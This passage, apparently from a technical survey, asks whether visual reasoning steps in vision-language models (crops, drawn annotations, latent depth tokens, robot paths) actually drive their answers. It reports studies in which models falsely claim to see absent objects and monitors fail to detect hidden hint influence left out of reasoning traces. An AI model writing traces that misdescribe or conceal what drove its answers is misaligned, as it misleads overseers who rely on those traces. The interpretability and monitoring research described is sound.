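| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −0.55 | −3.16 |

The drops caused by mistakes in the text were all statistically significant, but none of the average changes caused by wrong crops were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the crops. They attribute this to training that rewarded the models for including crops whether or not the crops showed anything useful.

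The two interventions aren't equivalent, though. A mistake in the text can state something false about the object, such as the wrong colour, which works like a swapped depth map. A misplaced crop usually just leaves the object out, which works like a missing map, and the object is still visible in the full picture. Liu and colleagues also held the text fixed when they changed the crops, so sentences the model had written after receiving a real crop could still contain information from it. Liu and colleagues describe their test as a diagnostic probe rather than strict causal identification.

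Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided the problem with fixed text. They replaced every crop with a random part of the same picture during the run and let the model react. They also tested newer models. These are the results on V*:

| Model | No crops | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the limit on crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
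| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes answers equally well with real crops, random crops or no crops, which confirms the earlier result. But that result does not extend to Mini-o3 or the two Qwen3-VL models, which lost between 48 and 64 points.

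### Is an unused crop a pretence?

DeepEyes could answer 83.3 per cent of the questions from the full picture alone, so the evidence was usually in both the picture and the crops. If its answer stays the same when the crops are changed, the model may be ignoring them, or it may be using them to confirm what it has already seen.

Wang and colleagues looked for smaller effects by measuring confidence. Just before and just after each crop, they made the model choose an option and recorded the gap between the probability of the right option and that of the most likely wrong one. They compared the gap after the real crop with the gap after a random one. If the gap is 0.1 before the crop, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.3 after a random one, the content of the crop accounts for 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the 0.6 increase, and the other 0.2 would have come with any crop.

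| Model | Rise in g after the real crop | Rise in g after a random crop | Due to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer rose sharply after it zoomed in, but it rose almost as much when the crop showed a random part of the picture. Wang and colleagues treat this as a third route to the answer, in which requesting a crop has its own effect. The same could happen when a model requests a depth map.

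In Qwen3-VL-8B, the content of the crop mattered, but only for some questions. In 64 per cent of cases, the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop, and the crop made almost no difference. In the other cases, its content added 0.55 on average.

Written reasoning often comes after the answer is settled, too. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) checked which answer a model would give after each step of its reasoning. When the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right, its answer was typically fixed before it wrote anything. The version trained to reason at length typically took six steps to reach that point.

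A redundant visual step is not necessarily a pretence, but the model may misdescribe it. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop in each run with one that either contained the object in question or did not, then checked what the model wrote next.

| Model | Claimed to see an absent object | Failed to see a visible object |
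|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |

DeepEyes almost always wrote that it could see the object, whatever the crop showed. Here the trace does mislead readers, who would take the sentence as a description of the crop. CodeV made the opposite error, even though its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right place.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained DeepEyes and tracked both problems during training. Accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, while the rate of false claims to see the object rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent. As the model needed its crops less, its statements about them stopped showing whether the object was there. This fits the idea that the evidence was available in both the full picture and the crop. It also suggests that the misleading statements arose because training that rewards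 right answers doesn't penalise a false description of the crop when the full picture is enough to answer correctly.

Redundancy may also explain why some models depend heavily on images they generate themselves. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) tested models that generate intermediate images and feed them back into the next step. Removing or corrupting the image had a larger effect than removing or contradicting the text, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found for crops. A crop repeats part of the input, whereas a generated image of a half-solved puzzle can record progress that isn't in the input. Depth maps fall somewhere in between, since the model may or may not be able to work out the same distances from the photograph.

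### When a changed answer is a reaction to strange input

The large drops with random crops may overstate how much the newer models rely on what they see. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2 per cent with no crops, and real crops added only 6.9 points. If random crops had only removed the useful information, accuracy should have fallen to about 84 per cent, but it fell to 30.4 per cent.

According to Wang and colleagues, the models often detected that the crop didn't match the one they had requested and tried again, until they reached the limit without giving an answer. The models were therefore responding to the content of the crops. When the researchers then forced an answer, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below its level with real crops. Even so, a drop of 60.7 points doesn't mean that 60.7 per cent of the answers originally came from crops.

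A swapped depth map could cause a similar problem. If a model detects that the map contradicts the photograph, its reasoning may focus on the contradiction, and a changed answer would then show only that the model had detected it.

Researchers have several ways to rule out such reactions. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) describes an experiment that replays a model's reasoning up to a chosen point, replaces one of the visual reference vectors the model calls up as it reasons with a donor vector, and lets the model continue. A sham replay with no replacement reproduced the original run exactly, so replaying alone did not change the output. The effect on accuracy persisted when each donor vector was rescaled to the size of the one it replaced, which makes it more likely that the vector's content mattered and not just its size.

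*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tests whether a model's answers change when an image editor removes one object from a photograph. Because the editor may leave traces, the study also runs photographs through it with an instruction to change nothing. Removing an object shifted the answers more than this control edit did. The equivalent control for a depth map would be to render the correct map with the same software used for the swapped-in one, and check that the answers stay the same.

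### Drawings on the picture

In Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), *See2Think*, the intermediate steps are drawings that a model adds to a picture, such as a highlighted object, an auxiliary line or a label. A separate image editor carries out each instruction and returns the result, and the original picture stays available. The benchmark has 1,200 problems: 600 about diagrams and puzzles, 200 about 3D scenes and 400 about real-world situations. Yan and colleagues ran four models in four settings:

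- The model reasons in words only.
- It plans drawings, but nobody makes them.
- It gets its drawings back.
- It gets back drawings in which the editor has deliberately changed something important.

| Model | Words only | Planned drawings | Real drawings | Corrupted drawings | Answers changed by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
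| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

Real drawings didn't help much. Only o3 did best with them, and GPT-5.5 scored 5.6 points lower with them than with words alone. But every model was less accurate with corrupted drawings than with real ones, so a visual step can influence answers without improving them.

Corruption changed between a third and a half of the answers but lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 points. Many of the changes must have been from one wrong answer to another, or from wrong to right. Some may also be ordinary variation, because a model can give a different answer when it repeats a problem. Measuring that variation would require running the setting with real drawings twice and counting how many answers differ.

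The effect was concentrated in the 3D scenes, where average accuracy fell from 63.6 to 50.0 per cent. Yan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, judge from each trace whether the reasoning used the drawing. In the 3D scenes, corrupting the drawing lowered accuracy by 15.5 points when the reasoning clearly used it and by 3.5 points when the reasoning ignored it. A reader who sees the model refer to a drawing in these scenes therefore has some reason to believe that the drawing mattered. This didn't hold for the other problems. Even when the reasoning clearly used the drawing, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on diagrams and puzzles and rose slightly on real-world situations.

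The 15.5-point figure may be a little high. GPT-5.4 had both the correct answer and the model's answer when it judged each trace, so it may have given high marks to runs that succeeded by chance. Those runs would tend to do worse on a second attempt anyway.

People checked 120 of the corruptions, and only 68 (56.7 per cent) met all five criteria, which included looking plausible and leaving the rest of the picture intact. On those 68 problems, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, from 29 right answers to 23. The change is in the same direction as the main result, but six problems are too few to show how large the effect is.

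Ordinary drawings had faults as well. GPT-5.4 rated how well each returned drawing matched the model's request, from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.616 for GPT-5.5, 0.614 for o3, 0.630 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.594 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The requests scored above 0.95 for relevance. A trace might contain a sensible instruction to mark the red cup, followed by a picture with the mark in the wrong place, so someone inspecting the trace has to check the picture as well as the instruction.

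### Causes that the trace leaves out

Changing a visual step can show that the step affects the answer, but it can't rule out other influences. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues studied one such influence, a misleading hint in the text. They used geometry problems in which the picture contains the whole question, including the answer options. The text only asks for an answer, so it should make no difference. They added a hint towards a wrong option to the text, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B."

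They ran each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without, and kept only problems that the model usually solved by itself. The effect of the hint is

P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

Most of the hints made all four models more likely to choose the wrong option. A remark attributed to a professor had more influence than one from the user, and an indirect hint written as a line from a computer program had the least.

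Next, a second model acted as a monitor, reading the reasoning and trying to determine what had driven the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used two versions of this task. In one, they told the monitor that there might have been a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they didn't mention hints and asked whether the first model had relied mainly on the text or on the picture. A perfect monitor would score 1.0, and guessing would score 0.25.

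The results depended on how developers had trained the monitored model. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL wrote short reasoning and seldom mentioned the hint, so the monitor that looked for hints did poorly. But gaps in the reasoning often revealed that the model had used it. In one example, the model calculated an angle of 55 degrees, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose 90 degrees, the hinted answer. The hint monitor classified the model as having ignored the hint, while the monitor that compared the text with the picture correctly flagged that the answer didn't come from the picture.

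The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking wrote at length and mentioned the hint more often, which helped a monitor that had been told what to look for. Without that information, the monitor often treated the long, coherent discussion of the diagram as evidence that the model had relied on the picture. A different monitor did no better at this task, and in a smaller check GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original monitor. A weak monitor therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty, although the study didn't test the strongest current models as either the monitor or the model being monitored.

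The traces in that experiment were text, whereas a depth map cannot represent a professor's opinion or the order of the names. If a hint leads the model to the wrong object, a correct map at least contradicts the answer. But if the hint favours the right object, the map agrees with the answer and does not show that the hint influenced it.

A model's written explanation can also omit things in the image that influenced its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measured how far the answer probabilities of eight open models shifted when an object was removed from the photograph, and whether the explanation mentioned that object. Some explanations omitted an object whose removal shifted the probabilities a lot, and others mentioned one whose removal barely changed them. Explanations written after the answer tracked the influential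 objects better than reasoning written before it.

To find such causes, an investigator has to keep the visual step fixed and change the input. For example, they could keep the same depth map of the cup and the ball but add a hint or remove a third object from the video.

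## What does a depth map decoded from hidden tokens show?

CoVT, the model in *Chain-of-Visual-Thought*, reasons with latent tokens. A decoder can turn these tokens into a depth map, but the model never receives that picture. To swap one depth map for another, an investigator therefore has to know what represents the map inside the model, which is less obvious than with crops or camera poses.

### How CoVT writes and decodes its tokens

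CoVT is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that writes up to 20 latent tokens before it answers. There are four kinds, and its developers trained each to match the output of a different vision model:

| Kind of token | Number | Vision model | What the tokens must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 8 | SAM | Outlines of objects |
| Depth | 4 | Depth Anything V2 | A depth map |
| Edge | 4 | PIDINet | A map of edges |
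| DINO | 4 | DINOv2 | A description of each image patch |

The paper's main results use 16 of these tokens and leave out the edge tokens. In the trace, the tokens fill gaps in a stock sentence. The four depth tokens follow the words "the depth map of the image is" and come before the answer.

Turning the depth tokens into a picture takes four steps:

1. A trained projection layer converts each depth token into a vector Tᵢ of a suitable length.
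2. Depth Anything processes the original photograph. Four layers of its network each supply a set of features Fᵢ, with one vector for every position in the picture.
3. The decoder multiplies each token's vector with one set of features, which gives one number per position. A function called softmax then makes these numbers positive and scales them to add up to one.
4. The decoder averages the four resulting maps.

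In symbols:

D̂ᵢ = softmax(Tᵢ · Fᵢᵀ)

D̂ = (D̂₀ + D̂₁ + D̂₂ + D̂₃) / 4

The training loss includes the absolute difference between the decoded depth map, D̂, and the depth map that Depth Anything produces for the same photograph. CoVT, like Ψ-0.6, can therefore learn Depth Anything's mistakes.

Training has four stages:

1. Comprehension: the tokens appear in the input, right after the image, so that the model learns what they mean.
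2. Generation: the developers reword the questions and answers so that the model has to produce the tokens itself.
3. Reasoning: the model writes the tokens as part of its thinking, then answers.
4. Efficient reasoning: the training examples leave out some kinds of token at random, so that the model doesn't settle into one fixed pattern.

The last stage matters for inspection, because it gives the model practice at answering without its depth tokens.

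### What the accuracy gains show

CoVT's scores rose most on questions about depth. CV-Bench, the main benchmark, also has questions about counting, distance and the positions of objects.

| Version | CV-Bench, all questions | CV-Bench, depth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.5% | 72.8% |
| Segmentation tokens only | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| Depth tokens only | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Segmentation, depth and DINO tokens | 80.0% | 86.8% |
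| All four kinds | 79.8% | 89.2% |

Part of the gain came from practice on similar questions. The training data included 5,000 examples about relative depth, and the same model trained on the same data without any latent tokens scored 76.6 per cent on CV-Bench. Another version that wrote 16 ordinary tokens, which didn't have to match any vision model, scored 75.7 per cent. Extra tokens evidently help only when they are trained to match the vision models. The paper gives this comparison only for CV-Bench as a whole, so it's unclear how much of the 14-point rise on depth questions came from practice.

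The comparison doesn't show that CoVT computes its answers from the depth map that a person sees. As with perception tokens, the training may have improved the model's general ability to judge depth. One result that supports this explanation is that segmentation tokens, which decode into outlines rather than distances, raised accuracy on depth questions by 8.0 points on their own, compared with 10.4 for the depth tokens. However, outlines may also help directly by showing which object is which.

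*Chain-of-Visual-Thought* uses decoded pictures to explain a gain in accuracy. In one example, the depth map shows the layout of the scene and the edge map shows the borders of two boxed objects. According to the paper, adding edge tokens raised accuracy on depth questions by 2.4 points because the two kinds of map complement each other. But accuracy on distance questions fell by 2.0 points at the same time, and a single pair of pictures can't show why an average changed.

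### Why the decoded map can flatter the model

The decoder for Bigverdi and colleagues' perception tokens receives only codebook numbers, so any shape in its depth map must come from them. CoVT's decoder also receives features that Depth Anything computed from the original photograph, so sharp outlines in its depth map may come from those features.

In the formula, the decoder multiplies the features at every position by the same token vector. The token therefore supplies one set of weights for the whole picture, and any difference between the cup and the ball comes from the features.

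Suppose each position had only two feature numbers, the first of which was larger for nearer surfaces. In one photograph the cup is nearer, and in another the ball is. The token is (1, 0) both times:

| | Cup | Ball | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph, features | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| First photograph, decoded value | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Second photograph, features | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
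| Second photograph, decoded value | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Both maps show the right order, although the token is the same for both and contains no information about either scene. A model could in principle output the same four depth tokens for every photograph and still get a convincing depth map each time.

That would require one fixed set of weights to be enough to read depth from Depth Anything's features, because the token acts as the probe weights in CoVT's decoder. This is plausible, since Zou and Marttinen's probe on Qwen3-VL-8B read the depth order of two objects with one fixed set of weights, and a depth extractor's features should be at least as easy to read.

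All this is an inference from the design, not a measured result. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* doesn't report how much the depth tokens vary between photographs, or what happens when the decoder gets the wrong ones. A simple control would test it:

1. Run CoVT on two photographs of different rooms and save the depth tokens from each.
2. Decode the first photograph's features with the second photograph's tokens.
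3. Compare this map, and the map made with the right tokens, with Depth Anything's own map of the first photograph.

If the wrong tokens produce a map about as accurate as the right ones do, the detail comes from the extractor. If they produce a much worse map, CoVT's tokens contain something specific to their own photograph. Zou and Marttinen ran the reverse of this control on their probe, keeping its weights but substituting features from an unrelated picture. Accuracy fell about as sharply as with a grey picture, so the depth information was in the features, not the weights.

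The segmentation and edge pictures have the same weakness, because their decoders also use features from SAM and PIDINet. The developers tried a version in which the tokens had to match the extractor's features directly, so the tokens themselves would have to describe the photograph. With depth tokens only, that version scored 77.0 per cent on CV-Bench, compared with 78.7 for the usual method, so the more accurate design produces maps that are harder to interpret.

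Decoding CoVT's tokens requires running Depth Anything on the photograph, so an inspector could look at Depth Anything's own map instead. The decoded map adds information only where it differs from that one. If Depth Anything puts the cup nearer and the decoded map puts the ball nearer, something is wrong with the tokens or the projection layer. If the maps agree, the tokens may be accurate, or the decoded map may come mostly from Depth Anything's features.

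### What the decoded map leaves out

CoVT writes its answer using what its own network computed at the positions of the latent tokens, without using the projection layer or Depth Anything. Information that the projection layer discards can therefore affect the answer without appearing in the map. For example, if a token had three numbers and the projection layer used only the first two, the third could record that the question named the cup first without changing the decoded map.

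Averaging also hides disagreement between the maps. If two of the four maps show the cup nearer and two show the ball nearer, the average may show the cup and ball at the same distance. A person can avoid this by looking at the four maps separately.

The wording of the trace can also suggest that a map mattered when it probably didn't. In one example from *Chain-of-Visual-Thought*, the user asks for a description of a felt scene and the number of clouds in its sky. CoVT's trace begins with "Because the segmentation of the image is" and goes on to the depth map. The model then counts four clouds, which doesn't require knowing how far away they are. CoVT learned this sentence pattern in training, so "because" is weak evidence that the model used the depth tokens.

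### Replacing CoVT's tokens

At least two studies have intervened on CoVT. In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) replaced CoVT's tokens just before the model used them and left the photograph and question unchanged. They split CV-Bench into a 2D part and a 3D part, which contains the questions about depth and distance.

| Replacement | 2D questions | 3D questions |
|---|---|---|
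| None | 76.26% | 80.83% |
| Copies of the first token | 76.26% | 80.83% |
| Noise with the same mean and spread as the real tokens | 74.65% | 79.17% |
| Zeros | 58.97% | 69.00% |
| Pure noise | 21.39% | 19.00% |

With matched noise, CoVT lost less than two points on either part, so it didn't need the exact content the researchers replaced. The larger losses are harder to interpret. The 3D questions offer two options, so a model without depth information would be right about half the time. The score of 19 per cent with pure noise therefore suggests that the noise stopped the model from giving usable answers. Unusual input may also explain part of the drop with zeros.

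The appendix describes replacing the input vectors of the placeholder tokens that mark where CoVT's latent tokens go. Those vectors may be the same for every photograph, which would explain why copying the first one made no difference. In that case the test replaced a learned marker, and the network's later layers, which have access to the photograph, could still have computed depth information at the same positions. It's also unclear whether the test covered only the depth tokens, as the results table indicates, or the segmentation and DINO tokens too, as the appendix suggests.

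*Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) addresses the question more directly by intervening on the hidden states of the latent tokens in CoVT and three other models, Mirage, SKILA and Monet. Removing, replacing or reordering the latent tokens had little effect on the probability each model assigned to its own answer. The same changes to the written reasoning were typically more damaging. The paper calls the latent tokens "decorative positions", but leaves open the possibility that they help in other ways, such as by giving the model more steps of computation or changing which parts of the photograph it attends to.

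The comparison with words may be a little unfair for CoVT, because the words around the tokens in its published examples are mostly stock phrases. Scrambling them may disrupt the expected format without removing any reasoning. Changing the latent tokens had a small effect regardless of that comparison, but neither study swapped in depth tokens that implied a particular wrong answer.

### Depth as vectors and depth as codebook numbers

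Zhang and colleagues also trained their own models, which gives a cleaner test of depth. Some of these models represented depth as continuous vectors, like CoVT, and others as codebook numbers, like Bigverdi and colleagues' perception tokens. The models answered 372 questions by picking the nearest of three to five marked points. The researchers then replaced the models' depth tokens with either tokens made from a reference depth map or random tokens.

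| Model and form of depth | Own tokens | Reference tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B, vectors | 74.46% | 74.73% | 72.58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, vectors | 68.55% | 67.74% | 67.20% |
| LLaVA-13B, codebook numbers | 77.69% | 78.76% | 68.82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, codebook numbers | 71.24% | 80.64% | 51.34% |

With random vectors, the models got only five to seven fewer answers right. With random codebook numbers, LLaVA got 33 fewer right and Qwen 74 fewer, while better codebook numbers gave Qwen 35 more right answers. Earlier work on perception tokens had shown a gain in accuracy, but not that the tokens in the trace caused it. Here the answers clearly depended on the depth the model had written. The three researchers, two of whom had also worked on perception tokens, say they aren't claiming that codebook numbers are always better.

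Qwen scored 58.87 per cent when trained to give only the answer and 68.55 per cent with depth vectors added. Random vectors in their place still gave 67.20 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on what the depth vectors contained. Some of the gain may come from the short explanation that the models with depth tokens wrote before answering, which the answer-only version did not write.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Mirage with depth maps. It scored 26.08 per cent on these questions, the same as guessing, so its results can't show much about how a model uses depth.

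### Monet and other models trained mostly on crops

Other studies explain more fully why models ignore latent tokens, but they mostly examine models trained on crops, marked-up pictures or planning puzzles rather than depth maps. The closest geometric case is 3DThinker, whose first-stage model did equally well with its latent tokens set to zero.

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Monet, a model that generates latent tokens while answering questions about detailed pictures. They replaced every latent token with the same fixed set of numbers, across all positions and questions. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 points on HR-Bench 4K and 0.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

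The researchers also compared the tokens that Monet and two other models, LVR and Mirage, produced for different pictures and questions. The tokens were very similar, and became more so as each model produced more of them. If the tokens hardly vary, replacing them with a constant removes little information. To check what Monet's tokens contained, the researchers wrote 30 new questions about the same parts of the pictures. Monet got 23 right when it had the pictures, but with only the latent tokens it did worse than a model that guessed from the text of the question.

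Near-identical tokens would be easy to notice if a decoder turned them into near-identical pictures. But a decoder like CoVT's could hide the similarity, because it could combine the same token with each photograph's features and produce a different, plausible map every time. Nobody appears to have measured whether CoVT's depth tokens are nearly identical across photographs.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, looked for the cause in the training data. They tested four designs, LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn, by replacing the latent tokens with zeros, noise or tokens from an unrelated picture, or by skipping them. On both main benchmarks, every model's accuracy stayed within two points of normal under at least one replacement. Some replacements did much more damage. On another set of questions, zeros cut the accuracy of an early version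 of Monet from 76 to 41 per cent, but skipping the tokens gave 78, so the model didn't need them.

Better tokens hardly helped either, as accuracy rose by no more than four points when Viveiros and colleagues supplied tokens made from the correct crop. They attribute this to the crop repeating what is already in the picture, so training does little to teach a model to use it. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) likewise describes the original input as a parallel route to the answer.

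Viveiros and colleagues tested their explanation by training LanteRn on data in which the tokens mattered. In one version, they covered the relevant part of each picture, so only the latent tokens contained it. In another, the model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had been rotated, apply the same rotation to a second shape and choose the result from four options. The latent tokens there came from a picture that showed the rotation.

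| Latent tokens | Covered pictures | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Made from the correct helper picture | 75% | 86% |
| Made from an unrelated picture | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 59% | 25% |

Both models now depended on what the tokens contained. Although the rotation model had learned to use good tokens, it hadn't learned to produce them itself. When it had to write its own, it scored only 33 per cent, close to guessing.

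A model has more to gain from depth tokens than from tokens for a crop, because working out distances from a photograph is hard. The codebook results partly fit this idea. The answer-only version of Qwen was weak at the task, and the version with codebook numbers depended on them heavily. LLaVA, which was already good at the task, depended on them less. But Qwen's depth vectors were also meant to supply information it lacked, and its answers barely depended on them. The form of the tokens, or how developers train them, must also matter.

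### What boundary markers do

If the content of latent tokens matters so little, something else must explain why models that write them often score higher. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the latent tokens from the boundary markers, two special tokens that switch the model into and out of latent reasoning. They studied two training stages each of ILVR, Monet and their own model, MVH, which they designed to give its latent tokens as much visual content as possible.

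Changing the content of the latent tokens changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The researchers then retested each model on the questions it had answered correctly with latent tokens but wrongly without them, giving it only the two boundary markers with no latent tokens between them. In most of the MVH and ILVR settings, the model still answered 78 to 100 per cent of these questions correctly. Monet's final version was an exception, and some of the percentages are based on few questions.

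Some models depended on the markers. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy by 58.5 points in the first version of MVH and by 65.1 in the first version of ILVR, and both models got stuck in a loop of restarting latent reasoning. Monet's accuracy hardly changed. So models with similar scores can depend on quite different parts of the trace.

Guo and colleagues also ran a swap test similar to the one missing for CoVT. They inserted latent states from one question while the model answered another, sometimes about the same picture. If the states carried usable visual information, the answer should sometimes have changed to the one that fitted the first question. This happened in 5.3 to 12.7 per cent of cases, below the 25 per cent expected by chance.

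Despite these results, the latent positions may still have a function. In MVH and ILVR, attention to the picture was more concentrated while the model wrote latent tokens than while it wrote the answer. The positions might therefore help the model process the picture without storing information from it. A depth map decoded from such tokens could be accurate and still show nothing that the model later used.

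CoVT differs from these models in that its version with 16 unaligned tokens did slightly worse than its version with none, so the mere presence of tokens doesn't explain its gain. Alignment could still have produced the gain by improving the network's weights during training, leaving the exact content of the tokens unimportant afterwards.

### Is an imperfect view better than none?

Even an imperfect decoded map gives a person something to look at, whereas Monet's latent tokens come with no comparable decoder. Decoding is optional in *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (CoVT). According to its public code, the layers needed for decoding add about one billion parameters to the model's seven billion, and they are used only when a user asks for a picture, since the model can answer questions without them.

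Developers can also use decoded maps to find and investigate failures in training. If a map is blank, or puts a distant wall in front of the cup, they know that training the tokens has failed, at least for that photograph. They couldn't tell this from bare vectors. The map is useful for this purpose even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

The reply is weaker when the map looks right. Someone who sees a sharp, correct depth map may believe they have checked the model's reasoning, a mistake they wouldn't make with no view of the tokens. Decoding takes little compute, so this risk is easy to reduce. Along with the usual map, the software could display the four separate maps, Depth Anything's own map, and a map decoded with another photograph's tokens. If the last one looks just as good, the user will know not to attribute the detail to the tokens.

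## Do depth and motion traces explain what a robot or a car does?

A person can compare a depth map decoded from CoVT's tokens with the scene, but not with an action, because CoVT only answers questions. With a robot or a car, a person can also compare the trace with how the machine moves. If a robot's trace shows a path to the red cup and its gripper then closes on the blue ball, the path didn't explain the movement. If the gripper does close on the red cup, that is weaker evidence that the path explains the movement, because the model may have computed the two separately from the same camera image.

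### Depth, path and action in MolmoAct

Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*, present a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters that controls robot arms. Given a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick up the red cup", MolmoAct writes three things in order:

1. Depth: 100 codebook tokens, of the same kind as Bigverdi and colleagues' perception tokens.
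2. Path: up to five points in the picture, joined by straight lines. The first point is where the gripper is now, and the others are where it should be later, up to the end of the task.
3. Action: a whole number from 0 to 255 for each way the arm can move.

With I for the picture, T for the instruction, d for the depth tokens, τ for the path and a for the action, the probability of the whole output is

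p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) · p(τ | I, T, d) · p(a | I, T, d, τ)

This order allows actions to be grounded in the depth and the path but doesn't ensure it, although Lee and colleagues write that it does. The last factor in the formula contains the picture I as well as d and τ, so the action can still depend directly on the picture. When a robot has a second camera on its wrist, MolmoAct writes no depth tokens or path for that view, although the action can depend on it too.

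The training data would make paths and actions match whether or not the model uses the path to choose the action. To make example paths, Lee and colleagues had another vision-language model locate the gripper in every frame of recorded demonstrations. Each example path therefore shows where the gripper went, and the example action comes from the same recording. A model that learned to predict the path and the action separately from the picture would still produce paths and actions that usually agree.

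The path also leaves out distance from the camera. If the line ends on the cup's pixels, the gripper could be touching the cup or stopping half a metre in front of it. The depth tokens could supply that distance, which is a good reason to write them first, but not evidence that the model uses them.

Lee and colleagues collected 87 instructions for 30 pictures from the internet, had several models draw a path for each, and asked people to choose between the paths. In more than 1,000 votes, people preferred MolmoAct's paths to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and HAMSTER, a model trained to draw such paths. The votes show that the paths are plausible, but not whether a robot would have followed them, since no robot moved in this test.

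### Redrawing the path

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained MolmoAct on 100 demonstrations with a clean bowl and a dirty one. They then gave it the ambiguous instruction "pick up the bowl", waited for it to predict a path to one of the bowls, and tried to redirect it to the other. Either a user drew a new path on the camera image, or one of ten participants gave a new instruction in their own words.

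MolmoAct's success rate was 75 per cent with a drawn path, 33 points higher than with new instructions. With new instructions, the rival robot model π₀-FAST scored 29 points lower than MolmoAct. Each figure comes from only 15 trials. Since 75 per cent of 15 isn't a whole number, the scores probably include partial credit for progress through the task.

This looks like an intervention on the path, with the scene unchanged and a different path leading to a different action. But MolmoAct works differently when a user steers it. Software draws the user's line onto the picture, and the model goes straight to the action:

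p(a | I⁺, T)

Here I⁺ is the picture with the line on it. The model writes no depth tokens and no path of its own. Lee and colleagues trained the model for this mode on separate examples, in which the line showed where the gripper went in the demonstration. The experiment therefore changes the input rather than a step in the trace. It shows that the model follows a line in the picture, but not that depth tokens or its own written paths guide its actions, because a model that ignored both could get the same score.

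A direct test would run MolmoAct in its normal mode, replace its generated path to the clean bowl with a path to the dirty bowl, and then let it generate the action. A similar test would edit the depth tokens so that they put the bowl 20 centimetres further away, and check whether the gripper reaches further. The paper's main experiments include neither test.

Steering lets a person take over, so it is useful even if the written path doesn't guide the action. But if the person relies on the written path to decide when to take over, the path must predict the movement.

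### What MolmoAct2 kept of the depth step

Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, present a successor whose standard version has no depth step. Writing so many tokens before every action had made the robot slow. A variant called MolmoAct2-Think keeps the depth step, with the same 100 tokens and the same codebook, but saves time by rewriting only the parts that have changed:

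1. Software divides the camera picture into a 10-by-10 grid and compares each square with the same square in the previous picture.
2. If the two are almost identical, the model reuses the old depth token.
3. Otherwise it writes a new one.
4. A second network, the action expert, computes the movement from the vectors inside the vision-language model, including those for the depth tokens.

The trace no longer includes a path, so a person can still check the depth map against the room but can't compare a planned movement with the robot's actual one. Parts of the map may also date from earlier pictures. If the model gets the cup's depth wrong in the first picture and that square doesn't change, the error stays in the map. A reader would need to know which squares are new to tell whether an error is new or carried over.

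MolmoAct2-Think has one feature that could help an inspector. In each layer, the action expert multiplies what it receives from the depth tokens by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate:

g = σ(w · c + b)

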